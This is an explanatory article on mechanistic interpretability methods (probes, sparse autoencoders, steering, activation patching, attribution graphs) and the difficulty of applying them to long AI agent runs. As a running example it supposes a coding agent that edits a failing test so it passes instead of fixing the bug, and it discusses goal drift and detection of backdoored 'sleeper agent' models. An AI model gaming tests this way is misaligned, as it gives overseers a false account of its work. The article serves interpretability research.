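# Mechanistic interpretability of long conversations and AI agents

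## Agents, forward passes and the tools for looking inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Developers don't write these computations by hand. They design a training process that adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the network performs well, which gives them a working system but no description of how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the task as reverse engineering: researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. By the paper's standard, someone who understands a network can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to control it more precisely.

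Most of this work now concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and most of the detailed findings concern a single prediction on a short prompt, such as why a model completes a sentence with a particular word. But many safety worries are about behaviour over longer stretches. An assistant's character may shift over a long conversation, or an agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) may go wrong somewhere in several hundred actions. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list behaviour that unfolds over many generated words as something current methods still struggle to explain. The way a model produces text helps explain why length matters so much.

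### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far to compute these probabilities. A small program then picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes.

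Within a pass, the network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can run to tens of thousands in a large model. The vectors then go through a stack of layers: 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, and 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer adds something to the vector at each token position and leaves the rest standing. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own: every layer reads from it and adds its result back in, and whatever one layer has written stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. In symbols,

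$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention term is in. The numbers that arise in a pass, in the residual stream or anywhere else in the network, are activations. They differ from text to text, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons, processes each token position separately. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head compares that position's "query" vector with the "key" vectors of that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the "value" vectors of the same positions, and adds the result to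 the residual stream at the current position.

An attention head attends only to its own position and earlier ones, so the activations at a position depend only on the tokens up to that point and do not change as the text grows. Serving software therefore stores the keys and values of all earlier positions and computes only the new position for each new token. The heads at the new position read the stored keys and values. An earlier pass can thus influence a later one in two ways, through the visible token it produced and through the activations stored at its position.

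*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the second route. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, as it wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it". At the line break, before the first word of the new line, the activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as candidate endings, and the model used these representations several tokens later to produce the final "rabbit". Suppressing the candidates affected the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. The visible text at that point doesn't show the candidates, but a researcher who has the text and the parameters can recover them by running the text through the network again, which reproduces the activations apart from small numerical differences.

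### From a model to an agent

A model on its own only extends text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary computer code that builds the prompt, calls the model, runs the tools it requests and feeds back what they return. The fixed text around the task is the scaffold: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and rules for the format of a tool request. (Usage varies, and some writers call the code a scaffold too.)

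When a user asks an agent to fix a bug that makes a shop's invoices come out one cent short and a test of the invoice total fail, the harness places this message after the scaffold and calls the model. The model generates a few sentences of reasoning and then a tool request, such as a command to run the test. The harness runs the command on a real machine, appends the error message to the text and calls the model again. This time the model generates a request to open the file that adds up the invoice. The cycle of observing, reasoning, acting and receiving a result repeats until the model generates a final answer instead of another tool request. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex works this way, with each tool call and piece of reasoning appended to the prompt for the next call.

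Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, write the loop down formally. With $m_t$ for the agent's memory at step $t$, $x_t$ for the new observation in tokens, $a_t$ for the action and $\mathcal{E}_t$ for the state of the environment,

$$m_t = u(m_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(m_t, x_t), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{t+1} = f_{\mathrm{env}}(\mathcal{E}_t, a_t).$$

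The function $u$ updates the memory, in the simplest case by appending text. The policy $\pi$ turns memory and observation into an action, and $f_{\mathrm{env}}$ describes how the outside world responds. In the bug example, $f_{\mathrm{env}}$ is the machine that holds the shop's code, which has no activations to inspect. A language model takes hundreds of forward passes to produce one action, even though the notation represents it as a single symbol, $a_t$.

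Suppose the repair takes 200 steps and the model generates 500 tokens of reasoning and tool requests in each. Generating those 200 × 500 = 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 forward passes. Tool results add no passes, since the network can take in a whole block of new text in the same pass that predicts the first token of the next step. But they do add to the length of the text. At 1,000 tokens per result, the text reaches 300,000 tokens by the end, and every head in every layer can read from any of those positions.

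A model can process only a limited number of tokens in one call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that this limit, called the context window, covers both input and output, and that an agent could exhaust it by making hundreds of tool calls. A harness may then drop old text or replace it with a summary. This also discards the removed text's stored activations, which makes it harder to trace a late action back to an early observation.

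A trajectory is the full record of such a run, including its instructions, reasoning, actions and results. A turn is one message from the user or the model, so all 200 steps may fall between a single user turn and the model's final reply.

*Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, distinguishes two levels of failure in a trajectory. A surface-level failure is visible in the output itself, as when one of the paper's web agents leaves the closing bracket off an otherwise valid action. In a trajectory-level failure, each output may look well formed, but the agent has decided to do the wrong thing. For example, an agent told to find a footballer's statistics on espn.com searches Google and ends up on Wikipedia. The bug-fixing agent would fail at this level if it edited the test until it passed and left the invoices a cent short. A separate concern in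 long conversations is persona drift, a model's gradual movement away from its trained assistant character.

### The tools

A researcher can recompute any activation in those 100,000 passes, but can't interpret a vector of several thousand numbers just by looking at it. Several tools make such vectors usable.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations. A linear probe has the form

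$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, the weights $W$ and the offset $b$ come from labelled examples, and $g$ converts the raw score into a prediction, such as a probability. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) applies probes to tool use. They read the model's state before each action of an agent and infer whether the task calls for a tool and how risky the next tool action is.

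A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. Looking at single neurons does not help much either, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers look instead for features, directions in the activations that stand for recognisable concepts. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of such directions $d_i$ and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them,

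$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad \text{with almost all } z_i = 0.$$

Its training penalises reconstruction errors and large coefficients $z_i$, and the second penalty pushes most coefficients to zero. The training does not specify which concepts to find; people or other models label the features afterwards, using texts on which each feature is active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton et al. (2026) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One of the features responds to errors in code. Ideally, it would be active when the bug-fixing agent first opens the faulty file.

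**Steering** means adding a chosen vector to the activations during a pass and watching how behaviour changes:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The vector $v$ may be a feature from an SAE, the weights of a probe, or the difference between the average activations on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that do not. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an experiment in which turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge.

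**Activation patching** copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, one prompt might ask which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and a matching prompt might ask the same about the Colosseum. If copying the activation at one layer and position from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carries information about the landmark that the model uses. The size of the change in the output measures how much the patched component matters. The two runs must match in everything except the point of interest, and agent runs rarely do.

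A **circuit** is a set of connected model components that carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known circuit continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, the likely next token is C, and Elhage and colleagues showed how two attention heads in a very small model predict it. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the second B, a head in a later layer (an "induction head") attends to the position marked as preceded by B and raises the probability of the token there, C.

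An **attribution graph** shows which features are active on a given text and estimates their effects on one another and on the output. To build one, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a substitute made of 30 million features, kept the original attention patterns fixed, and calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to lead to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph accounts for only one output token, and producing 100,000 of them would be impractical.

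**Resampling** works on the trajectory and needs no access to activations. The researcher cuts the trajectory at some point, restores the environment to its state at that point, and generates many continuations to see how often an outcome follows. Suppose the bug-fixing agent edits the test at step 120. If 5 of 100 continuations from step 40 end with that edit and 70 of 100 from step 80 do, something between those steps made it likely, and the researcher can apply the other tools there first.

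### What a result can claim

It is easy to hear more in a result than the tool behind it can support. Three claims need keeping apart.

An accurate probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but little more. Barez and colleagues describe several ways it can mislead. The probe may have learned something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. Later layers may never use the information. A flexible enough probe can even fit noise, so careful studies train the same probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. Being able to read the property may still be enough for an alarm. The survey describes a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024 in the prompt, sets off a harmful policy. Their detector requires no account of how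 that policy operates. It uses the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether the model is doing something dangerous. Scores along that direction separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered case outscored a random normal one more than 99% of the time.

Steering or patching can establish a stronger, causal claim, that a direction changes behaviour. In the standard example, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers, and pushing activations along it strongly alters how often the model refuses. The push may still disturb several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Finding one direction that works also does not rule out others. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may represent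 refusal in several layers and components, of which the known direction is only a part. A direction that works on one kind of text can also fail on another.

The most demanding claim is that researchers have traced a mechanism. To support it, they must name the components, describe what passes between them, and show that intervening on each part has the predicted effect. Removing a proposed circuit should damage the behaviour, and running the circuit with everything else replaced by activations from a reference run should preserve the behaviour. Few small circuits do well on both tests. Barez and colleagues say a circuit usually explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, so "traced" is a matter of degree. The two-step path through Texas is also an incomplete account of the Dallas example, because Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut that contributes to the same answer.

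The agent that edits the test illustrates how the three claims differ. A probe at step 119 might predict that the next command will touch the test file. Subtracting a direction from the activations might make the agent repair the invoice code instead. To explain the mechanism, a researcher would have to identify which earlier positions the heads read from, what the network had computed there, and how that led to this command, which itself took dozens of forward passes to produce. Aghzal and colleagues studied a real web agent that invented page elements. They could predict the error from activations and correct most cases by steering, but they could not trace the mechanism.

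## Why most findings concern one prediction on a short prompt

To trace a mechanism, a researcher has to repeat the same computation many times, changing one thing each time and measuring the effect on the output. This is easy when the model only has to predict the missing last word of a short sentence, but very hard for an agent's run.

### The indirect-object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". A simple procedure can find it by listing the names, dropping any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains.

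Since the answer is one token, the model produces it in a single forward pass, and researchers can score it by comparing two numbers. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary", before scores are turned into probabilities, minus its raw score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this kind, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". A free-form answer has no such measure, because the model could write "Mary" at once, after several other words, or not at all, using "his friend" instead, and someone would have to decide which of these count as the same answer.

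Wang and colleagues built the sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with single-token names, places and objects. It is therefore easy to give each sentence a near twin. If the second "John" becomes "Mary" ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), the right answer changes to "John" and the rest of the sentence stays as it was. Patching then takes three runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In the first, the model processes the original ("clean") sentence and the researcher saves the activations. In the second, it processes the altered ("corrupted") sentence. The third run uses the corrupted sentence again, but with one activation, such as the output of a single head, copied in from the clean run. Writing LD for the logit difference in each run, the effect of the patch is

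$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, where the model favours "John". If copying one head's output raises the corrupted run's difference to 0, the effect is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5, so copying that output closes half of the gap between the runs. The two sentences must have the same number of tokens. If the first name in the corrupted sentence took two tokens instead of one, every later word would shift by one position and the copied activation would land on the wrong word.

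The experiment's result depends on how the two prompts in the pair differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the options for a sentence like this one. Changing only the second "John" changes both who receives the drink and where that person's name appears, whereas swapping the two names throughout changes who receives the drink but not where the recipient's name appears. Wang and colleagues varied name and position separately and found that the position of the repeated name affected the model's choice more than the name itself did.

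To test a finished circuit, researchers switch off the heads outside it, which also requires a fixed baseline. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These sentences keep the grammar but have no right answer. They averaged within each template because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

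The circuit has 26 heads. At the second "John", several heads detect the repetition and write the position of the first "John" into the residual stream. At the end of the sentence, "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) use this information to reduce the attention of "name mover heads" to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. With the other heads held at baseline, the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

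Even this account is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that do not normally move the name took over. Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for important heads on the same model and task using two methods, swapping the second name and adding random noise to its vector. The two methods identified different sets of heads.

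Researchers still choose tasks of this kind. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the indirect-object sentences to study why GPT-2 small gets some of them wrong. It uses them partly because success is easy to score and the results can be compared with earlier circuit work. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses clean and corrupted prompts to study how models count the letters in a word. Even *Conversations* (2025), a paper about steering how models converse, uses sentences that end in a single token for its patching.

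### Three assumptions that an agent's run breaks

Aghzal and colleagues argue that successful circuit studies all assume localizability, stationarity and a closed system. The bug-fixing agent that edits a test at step 120 instead of repairing the invoice code is again a useful example.

Localizability means that a small set of components and token positions within a single step is responsible for the behaviour. The indirect-object circuit takes up 1.1% of all head and token-position pairs, and anyone who reads the template knows to look at the names first. But the command at step 120 might depend on the user's message, any of 119 tool results, the model's own earlier reasoning, or a combination of these. Aghzal and colleagues point out that there is often no clear basis for guessing which positions matter. Many components may also each contribute a little, so that patching them one by one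 shows hardly any effect.

Stationarity means that the inputs stay the same kind, which gives researchers a fixed run to compare against. Templates guarantee this, so a researcher can generate 500 sentences from one and average over them. An agent adds text at every step and may also change its environment, so no two steps have the same input.

Building a twin of the whole run, identical except for one detail, is just as hard. Suppose a researcher changes one word of the error message that the bug-fixing agent received at step 12 and lets the agent continue. At step 13 it may open a different file, and by step 120 the two texts no longer line up. The researcher could instead keep steps 13 to 119 unchanged. The positions then match, but the text now contains a hundred actions that respond to the original error message rather than the changed one, and the model might never have produced such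 a text.

In a closed system, everything that determines the result lies inside the model and its prompt. GPT-2 small fits this description when it receives a sentence and returns probabilities for the next token. An agent's result also depends on the world. Aghzal and colleagues give the example of a web agent that visits a site before and after an update: the same computations inside the model can lead to success on one visit and failure on the other. Treating an agent as a closed system causes fewer problems when the question is narrow. Given the exact text up to step 120, the next-token probabilities still depend only on the network. But each tool result becomes part of the next input, so an explanation of the whole run has to include the machine that returned those results.

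Aghzal and colleagues accept that the existing tools give partial insights. In their web-agent experiments, patching showed which part of the prompt contributed to an error, but they could not tell from this what about that part caused the error or what to change. This is their objection to the view that more careful experiments will make these tools work for agents.

### Errors in the output and errors in the plan

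The assumptions hold better for some agent mistakes than for others, so Aghzal and colleagues separate surface-level from trajectory-level failures. Surface-level failures are visible in the output itself and include malformed tool arguments, wrong facts recalled from training and commands with invalid syntax. Researchers have already isolated the mechanisms behind many of these failures. For example, a missing bracket in an agent's command may still come from a few components at one position, even though the surrounding text keeps changing.

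In a trajectory-level failure, the agent decides to do the wrong thing. Sometimes a single misjudgement is enough to cause this, such as a mistake about whether an action is possible on the current page or what a tool call will do. In other cases the failure builds up over many steps, as when an agent persists with an approach despite mounting evidence against it. Aghzal and colleagues note that the model has already committed to the wrong plan by the time the wrong token appears, so correcting the output comes too late. They also concede that the line between the two levels is not sharp and that some failures will fall in between.

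Simple completion tasks, such as the indirect-object sentences, have been studied the most. Some work covers longer reasoning outside agents, where the three assumptions still roughly hold. Aghzal and colleagues think none of the three holds for trajectory-level failures of agents.

### Why the safety worries lie in long runs

Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. In agents, much of what one would want to catch develops over a whole trajectory. One example is goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal it was given. A user might ask for correct invoices, and a hundred steps later the agent might be acting only to make the test pass, with no single token that marks the change.

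An agent may also make a wrong decision and then run many steps properly before anything visibly goes wrong. According to Aghzal and colleagues, an early misdiagnosis by a coding agent can become the basis for a whole repair strategy, and an agent that picks the wrong tool may be unable to recover. Even a perfect circuit for the final command would then explain how the model carried out a bad plan without explaining the earlier mistake.

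Agents also take actions, so their mistakes can do harm that GPT-2 small doesn't do by writing "John" where it should write "Mary". An agent with access to a company's systems can delete files or send a payment before anyone reads the transcript.

Agent runs are now long. The nonprofit METR measures this with the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, such as 50%. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish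 a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The exact time horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even at the low end, a horizon of a working week would be about two days. The measure is also less informative about work where success takes judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results there: models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Time horizons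 are measured in human hours, which do not translate directly into agent steps or tokens.

### The case for starting with short prompts

The indirect-object work is still relevant to agents, because an agent's run consists of forward passes, and the same heads and layers that complete a short sentence also produce each token of a tool request. Sharkey and colleagues trace the field to the hypothesis that networks generalise because they share computation across many inputs. If so, a mechanism found on a short sentence should also appear on other inputs. Wang and colleagues similarly compare their task to the model organisms of biology, where close study of one species leads to discoveries that hold for others.

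Copying is the best example so far. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues described also appear in the GPT-2 small circuit. The circuit's name movers can copy many names besides "Mary". Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would output if it attended fully to a given name, and that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. An agent that repeats a file name from an error message also has to copy, so it probably uses similar components. But a component can have different jobs in different circuits. In this one, the induction heads help signal the position of the first "John" instead of continuing a repeated sequence.

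Short prompts also allow comparisons that are rarely possible in long runs. If two sentences differ in one word and the outputs differ, that word caused the difference. Researchers have begun to apply the same approach to agents, using pairs of requests that differ in a single verb, where one request leads the model to call a tool and the other does not.

Finally, a proposed mechanism for a short prompt leads to predictions that are easy to check. The circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating both names should confuse it. Between the trip to the store and the gift, they inserted a short sentence about the recipient, "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small now preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was only 0.4%, so extra length was not to blame. (They admit that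 someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, with enough effort.)

The same test also shows that the original account is narrow. With the extra five-word sentence, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, a pattern that the circuit analysis does not cover. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts used to obtain them. A researcher who suspects that a known copying circuit is at work in step 120 of an agent's run therefore has to test for it there, without a ready-made matching prompt to patch from.

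## The cost of tracing a computation across many tokens

The number of features to trace in an attribution graph grows with the length of the text, and so does the work of reading the graph. Attribution graphs therefore may not be a better tool than patching for long runs, even though they need only the text itself, while patching also needs a matching prompt.

### Building a graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. In one of its examples, a small 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

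The first step is to replace the model's MLPs with a trained substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, though it also uses only a few features at a time. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

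The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ measures how strongly each feature is present, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The decoders $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ turn the remaining features into an MLP output. The sum lets a feature found at layer 3 contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so the researcher doesn't have to follow a chain of near-identical features up through the network.

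The substitute is not accurate enough to use by itself. The largest one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, which excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. So the second step adds corrections for the one prompt under study. At each layer and position, the researchers add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. They also hold each head's attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream fixed at their values from the original run. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.

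Third, they calculate the effect of each feature on the others. A head with fixed weights only copies a fixed share of information from one position to another, which makes the direct effect of a source feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined strength of all direct routes between the two. A source with activation 2 and a connection of strength 0.3 contributes 0.6. The contributions to $t$ add up to the value that determines whether $t$ is active and how strongly. One backward pass, a calculation that runs from the target back towards the input, gives all the edges that lead into one target.

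The last step is pruning, in which an algorithm adds up the strength of every path from each node to the output and keeps the nodes with the most influence. With the default settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. For another acronym prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered this score from 0.87 to 0.70, and cutting it to 27 lowered it to 0.58.

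A person then groups similar features and labels the groups. In the "DAG" graph, three paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote its word's first letter, and all three lead to features that promote "DAG". Suppressing the features for one of these words in the original model also weakened the features for that word's first letter, as the graph predicted.

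### What the graph leaves out

With attention fixed, a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that an induction head found this token because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the option marked B without showing how the model picked 1945.

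The omission matters more in a long text. When the bug-fixing agent edits the test at step 120, a researcher would want to know why the model used one error message and ignored another from sixty steps earlier, which is largely a question about attention. Explaining an attention weight requires looking at pairs of features, one at each of the two positions, and Ameisen and colleagues expect this to make complexity grow quadratically. Neuronpedia (2026), a website that hosts interpretability tools, has announced circuit tracing with attention.

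Error terms also leave gaps in a trace. They affect later features but have no inputs of their own, so a trace that reaches one ends there. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku still had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. When researchers gave the model a garbled request for a program that searches for passwords, it refused, but they couldn't trace the refusal to its source because almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms. They think this happened because such text is unlike the transcoder's usual input. Server logs and file listings in an agent's run could cause the same problem.

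A graph also contains only active features. If the agent edited the test because a feature for "ask the user first" stayed inactive, the graph would not show that cause. The substitute may also reach the same output by a different mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the substitute and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but became less similar over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test on the original model.

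### How the numbers grow

A graph covering $N$ tokens and $L$ layers, with $k$ active features per token in each layer, has $N \times L \times k$ candidate nodes. With only four layers and 128 active features per token in each, a prompt of 250 tokens has 128,000 candidate nodes, and a text of 100,000 tokens has 51.2 million.

The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. A feature can affect only features in later layers, at its own position or a later one. With four layers, this leaves 6 of the 16 ordered pairs of layers and about half of the ordered pairs of positions, so an edge is possible for about 3/16 of all ordered pairs of nodes.

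| | 250 tokens | 100,000 tokens | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate nodes | 128,000 | 51.2 million | 400 times |
| Possible edges | about 3 billion | about 490 trillion | 160,000 times |
| Storage at 2 bytes per edge | 6 GB | almost 1 million GB | 160,000 times |

Most of these edges would be close to zero, so no one would store them all. But finding the important ones takes a backward pass for each target feature, and each pass takes longer on a longer text. Assuming four layers and 128 features does not inflate the numbers much. Ameisen and colleagues counted an average of 235 active features per token across all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which would still give 23.5 million nodes for 100,000 tokens. They report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges.

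The attention patterns that the method holds fixed also take up memory. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a single head's pattern over 100,000 tokens takes 20 GB, since it has an entry for every pair of positions. The paper gives a total of 3.84 TB for all the heads of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but its own figures of 34 layers, 8 heads per layer and 20 GB per head multiply to 5.44 TB.

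All of this is for one graph, and so for one output token. (Some researchers shrink the problem by building graphs whose nodes cover whole turns.)

### Neurons instead of learned features

Before building a graph of this kind, someone has to train a transcoder for the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, skip this step and trace the model's own MLP neurons. Most researchers had avoided neurons because they expected a behaviour to be spread over too many of them. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier work was wrong to look at the output of the MLP, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Circuits made of the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller.

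They also changed how to score a neuron's importance. Integrated gradients, the usual method, took ten backward passes in their setup. Their method, RelP, takes one because it treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant that depends on the prompt. They tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". When they held all but about 200 neurons at their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb form. When they held only those 200 at their averages, it lost nearly all of that preference.

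This result conflicts with a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, in which transcoder features did better than neurons on every measure. Arora and colleagues object that the comparison only discarded neurons with low activation and never ran the same tracing method on neurons. Their case is fairly strong for the number of units needed. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) adds some support, citing evidence that computation is also sparse in the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer and larger model from Alibaba. It is less clear whether people can understand the neurons as easily as transcoder features.

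For long texts, tracing neurons reduces the compute needed for each graph and avoids the error terms that come from an imperfect substitute, but it doesn't change how the number of edges grows. Even after Arora and colleagues kept only the 1,000 most important neurons for a one-sentence prompt, up to 500,000 edges remained to check.

### Reading the graph

Faster computers do not reduce the time a person needs to interpret the result. Graphs from Ameisen and colleagues often still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated that this work takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. It added that analyzing the thousands of words in a modern model's reasoning would require better methods and perhaps help from AI in reading the graphs.

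Suppose a graph takes three hours to read. Reading one graph for each of the bug-fixing agent's 200 steps would take 600 hours, or fifteen weeks of full-time work, even if every graph were as simple as one for a short prompt. Reading one for every generated token would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 years.

Building graphs became easier within months, when Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that generates them for popular open-weight models, with a web interface for exploring them. But people still had to interpret the results. When Arora and colleagues traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the program returned 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions by hand.

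*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, automates the interpretation. It first computes two sets of scores for each neuron: how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron promoted or suppressed each likely next token. It then groups neurons that score similarly on both. One language model writes candidate descriptions of each group, and another tries to predict the group's scores from each description alone. The system keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

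On the questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions did about as well as human ones at predicting which input tokens mattered (average correlation 0.77 against 0.78), and better at predicting the effect on the output (0.81 against 0.65). ADAG also found groups of neurons behind the harmful medical advice that a prompt elicits from Llama 3.1 8B, and steering these groups changed the behaviour. Automatic descriptions remove much of the labelling work that took hours in 2025. The account still needs checking, because a description can predict a group's scores well and leave out the reason the group matters. A person also has to choose the number of groups, and ADAG still holds attention fixed.

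ADAG reports, as a side result, that in passages of 128 tokens, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depended on text further back, which makes it harder to cut a long text into short pieces and trace each one separately.

### Tracing only part of a text

A simpler way to reduce the computation is to limit what goes into the graph. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds one graph for each line of code written by Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and trains a classifier to predict from the graph's shape whether the line is correct. To fit the work on a single GPU, the paper keeps at most 8,192 features per graph and skips any prompt longer than 550 characters. That limit is about 90 English words, far less than one of the bug-fixing agent's tool results.

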